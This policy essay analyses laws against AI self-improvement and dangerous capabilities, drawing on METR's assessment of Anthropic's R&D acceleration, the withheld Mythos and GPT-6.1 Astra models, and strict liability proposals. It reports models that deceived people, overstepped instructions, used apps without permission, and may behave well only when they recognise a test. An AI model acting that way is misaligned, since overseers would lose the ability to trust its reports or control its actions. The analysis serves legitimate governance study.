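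The main public evidence is a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025, including models Anthropic had never released and dating models by when most employees could use them. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could suggest a single jump followed by the old pace. The unreleased models make a lasting acceleration more plausible.

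| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main benchmark analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, using all its evidence | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising |

The overall judgement compares October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, and covers only well-specified tasks with gradable results. The team was not unanimous. The 95% interval understates the uncertainty because it reflects only the error in each model's score. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR assumes the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, and that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

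The 1.4 figure has two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR also warned that Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow and that its models are now close to the top of many of the tests.

METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors unrelated to AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest of these. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) adds that METR had no decisive evidence about AI's role and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it.

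The 80% figure could decide a court case. If the pace has doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, AI on its own would have raised the pace to 1.8 times the old rate. A law against doubling the pace *through AI* would not apply, but Anthropic's threshold would have been crossed, because its policy tests whether the total pace has doubled and AI is a plausible cause.

Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to keep other developers from speeding up. Partway through the assessment, the company also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities. METR did not ask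 to try the unreleased models itself. One member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, still considers the central finding significant, partly because METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. METR's finding about bottlenecks deserves less weight than the benchmark estimate because the analysis supporting it was redacted.

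### Why other measurements give such different numbers

Estimates of AI's contribution in 2026 range from less than twofold to twelvefold, mainly because they measure different things. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR gave this little weight. Anthropic also reported that its engineers were merging eight times as much code as in 2021–2025, but in the same essay it called eightfold "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

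If coding took half of a researcher's time and AI made it eight times faster, the same work would take 0.5 + 0.5/8, or about 56%, of the original time, so the researcher would be only about 1.8 times as productive. Models wouldn't necessarily improve 1.8 times as fast, because researchers share a limited supply of chips and many of their experiments fail.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used several economic models to estimate how producing eight times as much code affects a researcher's output, and found that coding agents alone more than doubled it in every model. He assumed the new code was as good and concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion. An earlier forum post, *My picture of the present in AI*, estimated the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6 times, up from 1.4 times at the start of the year.

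Anthropic has also suggested that its Mythos model makes employees four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets this to mean that the company would be equally happy with AI help or with no AI help and technical employees who could each do four hours of work in one. The essay describes a gain that large as very unlikely.

Surveys are weak evidence even when a company runs them formally. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it criticised the staff survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk from the model was very low, but mostly because of other evidence. In its own survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) asked how much more value AI helped them create rather than how much time it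 saved. The two can differ because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise not have done.

Tests of specific research tasks are more objective but stop being useful once models do too well. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model tries to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times the original speed in April 2026. By August, according to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic was reporting that its most concrete task-based tests had begun to "saturate", so they no longer measured further gains.

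How a company describes its results matters as well. Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

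### Four ways to write the ban

**Banning an ability.** A law could forbid any model that can do the work of an AI researcher. An inspector would give the model research tasks, such as speeding up training code or reproducing a known discovery, and compare its results with those of skilled people. A developer could technically comply by dividing the work among several specialised models, none of which can do a researcher's work alone. The inspector would then have to test the whole system of agents, including the software that coordinates them. The ban would also cover a model that nobody uses for AI research.

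ControlAI's plan bans an activity: it forbids "found systems" from improving one another. An inspector would review the history of the training code, the logs of AI agents, and records of who proposed each experiment and started each training run, and would interview staff. The obvious loophole is to have an employee approve everything. A regulator could make that harder by requiring the employee to explain each major decision without AI help, or by limiting how many changes one person may approve in a day. A developer could also move the work to a contractor or describe it as product engineering, so the law would have to cover any code used to build the next model, whoever wrote it.

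A law could ban progress above a set rate, such as twice the average pace of some earlier period. An inspector would need scores and dates for every internal model, much as METR did. A developer could delay testing a strong model, choose benchmarks on which scores can barely rise, or argue for a baseline that makes its current pace look normal. The measurement is also slow and imprecise. METR needed about a year of results, and where its central estimate is 2, the true figure could be 1.3 or 3.

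A limit on the rate of AI progress would also restrict progress that comes from human ideas. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Someone who mainly fears that AI will advance faster than humans can oversee it might want to limit this kind of progress too, but the rule would no longer be a ban on self-improvement.

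**Limiting the compute for automated research.** The last option is to cap how much compute AI agents may use when they work on AI. An inspector would check records of chip use, sorted by purpose, and read a sample of the agents' logs. Total compute is easy to measure, but its purpose is harder to verify because a developer could label the work as safety research or customer support, or have its agents use an ordinary customer account. The check that Anthropic dropped from METR's assessment was about a similar division of compute, so companies may resist this kind of accounting.

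Such a cap would also have to be extremely low. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs 2 × 10^11 FLOP for each token, so 10^20 FLOP a day would be enough for 500 million tokens. At seven tokens a second, Aguirre's figure for human thought, that is about 800 copies working around the clock. One H100 at peak speed could do that much computation in 28 hours. Even at a tenth of the efficiency, the allowance would be equivalent to 80 researchers working without breaks. An equally skilled model with a tenth as many active parameters would raise the numbers of copies and equivalent researchers tenfold.

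A ban on specific activities looks like the best basis for a law, because inspectors can apply it without estimating a rate of progress or proving what a model can do. It would work best if it prohibited AI from choosing research directions or starting large training runs but still allowed it to write code. Inspectors could then use compute records to decide where to look. Rep. Casar would have to make a similar choice in his proposed narrow bill against self-improvement.

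### The case for a ban

A ban on self-improvement would target the process most likely to make every other limit obsolete. A compute cap becomes less effective as training methods improve, and tests for dangerous abilities have to keep up with new models. Both problems get worse if AI does the research.

A rough calculation shows how much worse. If the compute in the largest training runs grows 4.6-fold a year and better methods are worth another threefold, effective compute grows 13.8-fold a year. Doubling the pace means two years of that growth in one, or about 190-fold. If actual compute still grows only 4.6-fold, better methods have to supply the remaining 41-fold. With methods improving that fast, a training run under MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP could match GPT-6 Astra in less than two years, instead of just over six.

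This calculation assumes that benchmark scores track effective compute, that the whole industry is accelerating as much as Anthropic, and that the pace would continue under a cap. With METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers, it gives about ninefold a year, which is close to some existing estimates. If compute doesn't grow any faster, a modest acceleration in overall progress still implies a much larger acceleration in training methods.

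Supporters also argue that there may not be much time. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, got a later date by extrapolating Anthropic's internal data: Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, and that research would plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of the year. Both forecasts call for caution because they extrapolate from a short period and because METR found that AI still can't do the most important parts of the research alone. But if a ban waits until AI can do those parts, it would have to stop a process that no longer needs many people.

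### The case against, and the replies

Opponents can argue that no agreed test for self-improvement exists. If a well-informed team with months of access can't tell whether progress has sped up by a factor of 1.3 or 3, a court is unlikely to do better. This is a strong argument against banning a rate of progress and a fairly strong one against banning an ability. It is a much weaker argument against banning an activity, since a judge can decide whether an agent started a training run without knowing how much faster the next model arrived.

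A more practical objection is that a strict ban would make AI companies give up ordinary tools that every other software company could still use. A narrower ban would avoid this but leave much of the current acceleration in place, because METR's account is mainly about AI helping people do research. Supporters therefore have to decide whether to undo that acceleration or only prevent the next step, autonomous research. Preventing autonomous research is far easier to defend politically, and it would still matter if such research turns out to be much faster than assisted research.

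A ban could also slow AI safety research, which benefits from the same tools. Congress could exempt safety work, but a better way to train a model to follow instructions may also make it more capable, so the exemption would need its own inspectors.

Secrecy is the hardest objection to answer. A data centre is visible from a satellite, but automated research runs on chips that also serve customers, and the most useful evidence about it is commercially valuable. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other labs how to go faster. A government inspector could see those details without publishing them, as tax inspectors do with company accounts. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic, which would at least give legislators the full METR report.

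METR's work suggests that inspecting a cooperative company takes only a few people. But Anthropic invited METR in and could refuse any request. Under a ban, companies would have a reason to hide the records METR relied on, so an inspector would need the power to demand them, protection for employees who talk, and permanent access to the logs. Even then, the inspector could examine only the companies the government knew about. As models get cheaper to run, a small group could automate its research on a few chips, without the staff or large data centre that would normally draw attention.

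## Finding a prohibited capability only after the model has been trained

Even an inspector with full access to a company's records cannot tell what an AI model will be able to do before it is trained. In 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because testing showed it was so good at hacking, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after tests found that it deceived people and overstepped its instructions. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act lists both hacking and deception as forbidden traits, so under that bill each company would probably have possessed an illegal model before the company knew.

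### Claude Mythos

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), early results during training suggested that Mythos would have very strong general abilities. For the first time, the company held a 24-hour review before letting staff use a model widely, to check that the model would not damage Anthropic's own systems. Mythos passed, and staff began using an early version on February 24.

In tests, Anthropic's Mythos model found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and exploited them without human help. On April 7, Anthropic announced that it would give Mythos only to a small number of partners that maintain important software, and only for security work. Anthropic's safety policy did not require these limits, so a less cautious company with the same policy could have sold the model to anyone.

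Six weeks passed between the first wide internal use of Mythos and the announcement. Anthropic writes in a separate risk report that its staff used the model heavily for coding and generating data. Leahy and Alfour write that unauthorised individuals also accessed it, and they mention a rumour that it leaked to China. They give no details of either, and the rumour deserves little weight.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

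OpenAI had already slowed down over the previous model, GPT-6 Astra. On August 7 it said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). After the July break-in at Hugging Face, it had also paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks to secure its research systems. On August 18, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it was still holding back its largest planned run while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

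OpenAI restarted a large run on August 28. Four days later, its post *Path to Astra* (2026) reported the restart and confirmed that GPT-6 Astra had reached the critical level.

The restarted run may well have produced GPT-6.1. In early September, OpenAI wrote that a new internal model, in training since August 28, had shown "unprecedented performance" in its benchmarks. The company did not name the model, but Mowshowitz takes it to be GPT-6.1. He says OpenAI set 10,000 agents running on it four days into training, and that by September 5 they had solved a Millennium Prize Problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. He argues that nobody could have known after a few days whether such a model would reliably do what its developers intended.

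OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). On September 28 it confirmed that it would not. Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was too deceptive and went beyond what people had asked it to do without checking back. Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026) reports that the model also used apps without permission.

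A regulator would face a different problem in each case. OpenAI might be able to train a later version to be more honest without making it less useful. Anthropic could hardly remove Mythos's hacking skills without making it a worse programmer, because finding a flaw and fixing it take much the same knowledge.

### A forbidden model that already exists

A company that plans a training run above a compute cap knows beforehand that the run is illegal. If inspectors arrive in time, they find chips and data but no dangerous model that someone could steal. Under a property ban, inspectors may find a finished model that the company has been using for weeks.

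OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* partly accounts for this possibility. If a model reaches a critical capability during development, the company requires safeguards whether or not it plans to release the model. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview*, the safeguards for GPT-6 Astra included encrypting saved copies of the model and a behaviour check that could block internal use.

A developer has to notice a capability before it knows that it needs extra protection. OpenAI began monitoring all of Astra's work with tools only after its August 7 finding. Before that, it required monitoring only for training and evaluation runs. OpenAI could monitor every new model this closely from the start, but it estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the inference compute of the monitored work.

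A company can also get much of what it wants from a model by using it internally. If Mowshowitz has correctly identified the model, OpenAI got a historic mathematical result from GPT-6.1 more than three weeks before it cancelled the release. A company that expected a regulator to confiscate its model would have a strong reason to use it intensively in the meantime.

### Verifying that a company has deleted a model

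A regulator could order the company to delete a forbidden model, but nobody has a reliable way to prove that no copies remain. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, take up 1.6 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. An inspector can watch a technician wipe a disk but cannot tell whether somebody copied the model beforehand.

Deleting the model would also mean deleting more than one version. Anthropic saves snapshots of a model at various points in training and keeps a version without safeguards for testing. A snapshot from the final week may be nearly as capable as the finished model. Anthropic's staff also used Mythos to generate data, and deleting Mythos would not delete that data or anything another model had learned from it.

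Even if every copy of a prohibited model were deleted, its developer might be able to recreate it. If OpenAI needed only a few days of reinforcement learning to turn an existing model into GPT-6.1, it could do so again. To prevent this, a regulator would also have to confiscate the starting model, which might be the basis of products already on sale.

Encryption would make deletion easier to check. If a company encrypted every copy from the first day and kept the keys in secure hardware, an inspector could watch the company destroy the keys, which would make the encrypted copies useless. However, a computer has to decrypt the model to run it, and anyone who had copied the decrypted model would still have it. Regulators could also look for chips running the forbidden model, though a small group of users would need so few chips that they could hide them.

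### Why tests miss abilities

Testers have to work hard to find out the most a model can do, a process called elicitation. For its biology tests, Anthropic gave Mythos tools and time to reason, and rewrote the prompts when the model failed. Anthropic also tested versions without safeguards and reported the highest score from any version. Even so, late in its evaluations, the company discovered oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model.

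Two teams can also reach different conclusions about the same model. Irregular, an outside security company, saw no successful attack by GPT-6 Astra on a fully hardened target, according to results OpenAI published. Astra also failed all seven hardest challenges in Irregular's test. But in assessments led by OpenAI's own experts, the model broke out of a hardened browser's protections and ran commands on the underlying computer. The two teams may have used different targets and time limits. An inspector who had seen only Irregular's results could reasonably have placed Astra below the critical threshold.

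Refusals also distort scores. A model that refuses to answer a dangerous question may still be able to answer it, so OpenAI counts refusals in its biology tests as successes to get an upper bound on the model's ability. GPT-6 Astra refused more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and some of its scores rose sharply. OpenAI attributes the rise mostly to safety training rather than greater ability. Counting refusals as successes makes OpenAI less likely to miss an ability, but a court would have trouble using a score that rises when the developer makes a model more cautious.

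Tests also become less reliable when models learn about their contents in training. OpenAI suspected that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench partly because it had learned about some of the test's software flaws this way. The company built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. While taking it, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. A legal test based on known attacks may therefore miss the new ones that matter most.

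A model can also improve after it passes a test for a banned ability. Longer reasoning, for example, tripled DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score on a mathematics contest. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* notes that advances in reasoning let the company improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. A certificate that a model lacks a banned ability would need an expiry date and a list of the tools the model may use.

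### Models that recognise a test

Some models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. OpenAI looked for signs of this recognition in simulations of ordinary use, where a test should be especially hard to recognise. In 9.6% of cases, GPT-6 Astra wrote that it might be in a test, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures exclude any recognition that the models did not write down. The AI newsletter Transformer reports concern that Astra may be pretending to be well behaved to pass tests.

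The same worry applies to Astra's best safety result. Sol often went beyond its authorised target in OpenAI's tests, but Astra never did. OpenAI presents this as evidence that Astra is better aligned. Mowshowitz finds the sudden drop to zero alarming, because Astra may have learned when it would be caught.

Isaac King objected that Mowshowitz would have interpreted any number as bad news. Mowshowitz replied that a drop of up to 50% or 75% would have reassured him. That at least makes his view testable, but a law could not sensibly treat a model that misbehaves occasionally as safer than one that never does. A regulator would need evidence from real use or from the model's internal workings to tell whether a measured rate of zero reflected the model's real behavior.

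Finding a prohibited capability only after training is a bigger problem for bans on deception than for bans on hacking. Testers know that a model can hack once it breaks into a computer during a test, but a model that is honest throughout a test may still lie to its users later.

### Forecasts from smaller models

Developers could discover some prohibited capabilities before training a large model if they could predict its abilities from smaller ones. A language model's error in predicting text falls smoothly as training compute increases, and some specific skills are predictable too. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute.

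Most individual skills are harder to forecast than overall performance. In *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024), David Owen of Epoch AI used smaller models to predict the scores of models trained with ten times as much compute. His forecasts were off by about 6 percentage points for the average across many tasks and by about 18 for single tasks. If a law banned models that scored above 50% on a hacking test, a model forecast to score 40% could easily turn out to be illegal.

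The 2026 models also show why a forecast of general ability is not enough. Anthropic found that Mythos had improved faster than the trend in its earlier models, yet it did worse than two of them on a test of evading DNA suppliers' order checks. GPT-6 Astra improved a great deal at hacking but not much on biology tests. A regulator relying on a general forecast would have worried too little about hacking and too much about biology.

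Warnings from partly trained models have been more useful. Early training results prompted Anthropic's 24-hour review, and OpenAI raised the possibility of a critical capability 25 days before confirming it. But by the time such a warning appears, the company already has a model that somebody could steal.

### Tests during training

Regular tests would at least shorten the time between a dangerous ability appearing and somebody noticing it, and the crucial choice is how often to run them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that companies typically plan tests during training as well as before and after release.

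The first version of OpenAI's framework called for a test at least every time effective training compute doubled, according to a forum post, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*. *A Brief Assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* supports frequent testing with the example of in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a new task from examples in its prompt. That ability went from barely present to fully developed over a fivefold increase in compute. Testing at every doubling would have meant at least two tests in that range, which might have given a developer time to stop.

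Compute is a poor measure for timing checks during reinforcement learning, though, because a short run can change a model's abilities so much. Under EU rules, OpenAI has committed to consider updating its safety reports at least every six months, and to revise them if later training changes a model's capabilities, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. The second commitment matters more, because the model that OpenAI began training on August 28 had solved its mathematics problem within eight days.

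A regulator could require a company to run automated tests on every saved snapshot of a model and halt training if any result exceeded a warning level. Automated tests are quick enough for this, but expert assessments like the one that found Astra's browser attack take longer. While it waited for the experts, the company would probably have to keep training or leave expensive chips idle.

### Safety cases before training

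Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases to argue that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). ControlAI would require a safety case before a company develops an AI system. That case is harder to make because the company doesn't yet have a system to examine.

On the day it confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1, OpenAI proposed a milder version in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which calls for structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity, which makes the rigour of aviation or nuclear power hard to match.

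The word "continues" makes this proposal much more practical than ControlAI's, because the developer can test the model it has so far. But it also means the document comes too late to prevent the first dangerous version.

A safety case written before training could still be useful if it concentrated on containment. Before anyone knows what the model will be able to do, a developer can explain how it will isolate the computers, encrypt the model and detect an escape, and inspectors can check those measures. The measures would make theft and escape less likely, but the developer could still unknowingly spend a large sum on a model that the law would require it to destroy.

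### Safety margins

Mowshowitz argued in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that no tester, however skilled, can find everything that internet users will get a model to do after release. He concluded that companies should set their thresholds low enough to allow for what testers miss. A legal limit has to allow for this too, and for how much the next model might improve.

The safety margin needed to stop before a model gains a prohibited capability can be very large. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of the 226 challenges in Irregular's FrontierCyber test, or 15%, and GPT-6 Astra solved 86, or 38%. Suppose a law banned models that could solve 30% or more. Sol would be legal and Astra illegal, and the developer would have had no result in between to show that the limit was near. A regulator who expected another jump of about 2.5 times would have to halt development at 12% to be confident of stopping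 in time, and Sol had already passed that level.

A property ban with that much margin would also stop many models that lack the forbidden ability. People criticise compute caps for the same reason, so the ban would lose much of its advantage over a cap.

### Whether a compute cap avoids the problem

Supporters of property bans can reply that a cap still requires guesswork, only earlier, because whoever sets it must choose a number of FLOP without knowing what developers will manage to build below it. Aguirre's cap, for example, would probably have allowed GPT-6 Astra despite the model's critical rating for hacking.

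GPT-6.1 might have been legal too. If OpenAI built it by training GPT-6 Astra further, the company could have used about 10^26 FLOP more before reaching the cap, and a short reinforcement learning run could well have stayed within that amount. MIRI's limit of 10^24 would have stopped both Astra models, and almost certainly Mythos, but MIRI admits that its limit is also a gamble.

The same objection applies to limits based on a model's prediction error. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of thresholds, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). One proposed measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text.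 A developer can track perplexity throughout training and stop at an agreed value, but OpenAI has not proposed a value, and nobody knows exactly which abilities a given value would allow.

A low compute cap still has an advantage. Regulators guess a safe limit once, in public, and can err on the side of caution. With a property ban, they have to judge each new model separately, and missing a single prohibited ability could be enough for a disaster, whereas an overly strict cap only delays useful models.

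A high cap doesn't have this advantage. The regulator would learn that the cap was too high when a legal model turned out to be dangerous, and would then have to deal with a finished model, just as under a property ban. To avoid that, the regulator would have to set the cap well below the compute used to train the first model it expected to be dangerous.

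## Strict liability for AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence

A compute cap and a property ban both require someone to decide in advance what is too dangerous to build. A liability rule lets a company build a system but makes the company pay for any harm the system causes. Along with compute caps, Anthony Aguirre's plan includes such a rule for AI that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once.

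### Fault-based and strict liability

Suppose a company is blasting rock for a new road and a stone goes through a neighbour's roof. Under fault-based liability, which American law calls negligence, the company has to pay only if the neighbour can show that it was careless. Under strict liability, the company has to pay even if it took every reasonable precaution.

American law applies strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting. The law professor Gabriel Weil explains in *Your AI Breaks It?* that these activities are uncommon and can put other people at great risk even when everyone involved is careful. He thinks developing frontier AI belongs in the same category.

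Courts might not hold AI developers strictly liable under the rule for abnormally dangerous activities. Ramakrishnan points out in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that courts usually apply this rule to people who use a dangerous thing, not to those who sell it. Some also refuse to apply it to anything in common use, so the argument for strict liability weakens as more companies build powerful models. A legislature could resolve this by declaring the activity abnormally dangerous, as Aguirre proposes. He cites as precedent the transport of explosives, poisons and radioactive waste, for which regulation and case law have established strict liability.

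### What Aguirre proposes

*Keep the Future Human* proposes in its appendixes that anyone who creates or operates a system with all three properties be strictly liable for the harm it does. Ordinary users would not be liable. Liability would also be joint and several, so a victim could collect the full amount from any responsible company and leave the companies to divide the cost. This matters when one company trains a model, another fine-tunes it and a third runs it.

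Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and could face criminal penalties in the worst cases. Aguirre justifies this by arguing that lawsuits take years and often end in fines too small to matter to these companies. Judges could also order a company to stop work that endangers the public, without waiting for an accident.

A developer can leave the strict regime through any one of five safe harbours.

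| Safe harbour | What the developer has to show |
|---|---|
| Small | Training compute and running speed below a threshold at least ten times lower than the caps, so no more than 10^26 FLOP and 10^19 FLOP/s |
| Weak | Performance roughly below human expert level at the system's intended tasks |
| Narrow | A fixed and quite limited set of tasks, for which the developer designed and trained the system |
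| Passive | Very little ability, even after modest modification, to act or do complex tasks without direct human involvement |
| Safe | Proof of safety and controllability, or a risk analysis that finds negligible expected harm |

A developer can qualify for the first safe harbour with credible estimates of compute. The others require a safety case approved by an agency or an agency-accredited auditor. A developer in a safe harbour is still liable for harm it causes through carelessness.

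### A price instead of a verdict

Under a property ban, a regulator must show that a model has a forbidden trait, while Aguirre's scheme puts the burden of proof on the developer. If a company cannot show that its system lacks at least one of the three properties, the liability rule still allows it to run the system but makes it pay the full cost of any accident.

Safe harbours bring back some need to judge systems in advance, because somebody has to approve the safety case. But a mistake at that stage matters less than under a ban, because if an auditor wrongly accepts that a system is passive, the system's victims can still sue for negligence.

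A company might sell a general AI agent that manages other firms' computer systems. If the agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $50 billion of damage, and victims could prove carelessness in one out of five such accidents, the company's expected cost is $50 million a year under strict liability and $10 million under negligence. The company would therefore remove one of the three properties if that reduced its profit by less than $40 million a year.

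Autonomy looks the easiest to remove. The company could have the agent propose each command and wait for an employee to approve it, which would probably also prevent some accidents. But if a customer can write a short script that approves everything, the system is not passive "even under modest modification", so the company would have to enforce the approvals on its own servers. It could hardly claim this safe harbour if it published the model for anyone to download.

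To remove generality, the company would probably have to train a specialised model. A filter that rejects questions on other subjects would not be enough, since the model behind it would still have broad training. The company could also make the agent worse than a human expert, but then few customers would want it.

A company that expected to make $500 million a year from the fully autonomous version would keep all three properties and accept the extra cost. Aguirre hopes that companies will choose not to develop full AGI until they can make it trustworthy, but they will do so only if they expect to owe very large damages. A company that is confident in its safeguards will underestimate those damages.

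The compute safe harbour is the weakest part of the scheme. By the usual count, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and most of Anthropic's 2026 models are below its limit of 10^26 FLOP. They would be exempt from strict liability, however autonomous and capable they were, unless Aguirre's fuller count put them over the limit. If methods improve tenfold a year, within a year a training run at that limit would produce as capable a model as a run at the cap does today, so an agency would have to keep lowering both the limit and the cap.

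### Measuring the three properties

The appendixes define each property in a sentence or two and give examples.

| Property | A system is strong in it if it... | Strong | Not strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | does many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without significant human oversight, or could easily be made to | Self-driving cars, financial trading bots | GPT-4 |
| Generality | has a wide scope, does tasks it was not specifically trained for, and can learn new ones | GPT-4, the game-playing system MuZero | AlphaFold, self-driving cars |
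| Intelligence | matches human experts at its best tasks or, if it is general, across a broad range | AlphaFold, MuZero, OpenAI's o3 | GPT-4, Siri |

A court could start from these definitions, but they include no test procedure or passing score. They also set a lower standard than Keep the Future Human's *Executive summary*, which describes full AGI as matching or exceeding "top human capability" in autonomy, generality and intelligence. A victim's lawyer would argue for the ordinary expert as the standard, and the developer's lawyer would argue for the best human in the field. GPT-6 Astra might meet the first standard but not the second.

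A court would have better evidence than a regulator who examines a model before release. It could use logs to count the steps an agent took without approval, and it could compare the agent's work with that of specialists given the same task, much as ControlAI's Andrea Miotti suggests comparing AI with remote workers. Generality would be harder to judge, because there is no agreed way to count tasks or decide how different they are.

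Ramakrishnan objects to drawing such lines at all. He compares three abilities: attacking critical infrastructure autonomously, finding flaws in sophisticated code, and finding flaws in simple code. He thinks they differ mainly in how much risk they create, and negligence law already weighs that risk against the reasons for releasing the model. Aguirre's three properties are also matters of degree, so the objection applies to them. However, under negligence law the victim must prove that the developer weighed these wrongly.

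The institute that Aguirre heads has since published a model bill for American states with a different test. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) covers developers that have carried out a training run above 10^26 FLOP and control a model that works in at least two cognitive domains, such as language and planning. The model must also be capable of causing a catastrophe, which the bill defines as any of the following:

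- at least 100 deaths
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people
- more than $1 billion of property damage
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure

Autonomy is no longer a condition for strict liability, and a developer cannot defend itself by arguing that the model acted on its own. This would simplify a trial but also remove much of the incentive to build passive systems. The company in the example above could add an approval step and still be strictly liable if a catastrophe occurred.

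The bill also applies its compute threshold differently, to the developer's largest run rather than to each model. A company with a run above 10^26 FLOP would therefore be liable even for a small distilled model, if that model was general and dangerous enough. The bill would not cover a company that had never exceeded the threshold, whatever its models did.

### When the damage exceeds what a company can pay

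Once damages exceed what a developer and its insurers can pay, liability gives the developer no further financial reason to prevent more harm. In an example from Weil's article in Noema, an AI system kills a million people, and the compensation exceeds everything the developer owns and any plausible insurance. A developer worth $200 billion has the same financial reason to avoid a $200 billion disaster as a $20 trillion one. Human extinction is the extreme case, since nobody would be left to sue.

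Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes using punitive damages to make companies pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that its developer can afford to compensate, the court would add an amount for the catastrophe that might have happened instead.

Suppose that releasing an agent brings a 1 in 10 chance of a break-in that costs $10 million and a 1 in 100,000 chance of a catastrophe that costs $100 trillion. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $1 billion. Because only one release in ten leads to a break-in and therefore a lawsuit, the court would have to award $10 billion, a thousand times the actual loss, to make the company bear that expected cost. If the true chance of catastrophe were 1 in a million, the right award would be $1 billion, and no judge could confidently tell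 which probability was correct. The larger award might also bankrupt a smaller developer.

*Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of his proposal, notes that current American law greatly limits punitive damages. Without that limit, a court could have treated the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face as a near miss and considered how likely the same failings were to cause something far worse.

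The approach works only if small accidents come before large ones. A system that behaved well until it was able to take over would give courts no earlier accident to punish. Weil concedes that liability would probably not deter enough in such cases. Companies might also learn to prevent the small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. In a discussion of the proposal, Weil agreed that this was a danger and replied that the formula should give heavy weight to how closely the small harm is linked to the large one. That is sensible, but it requires another estimate that nobody yet knows how to make.

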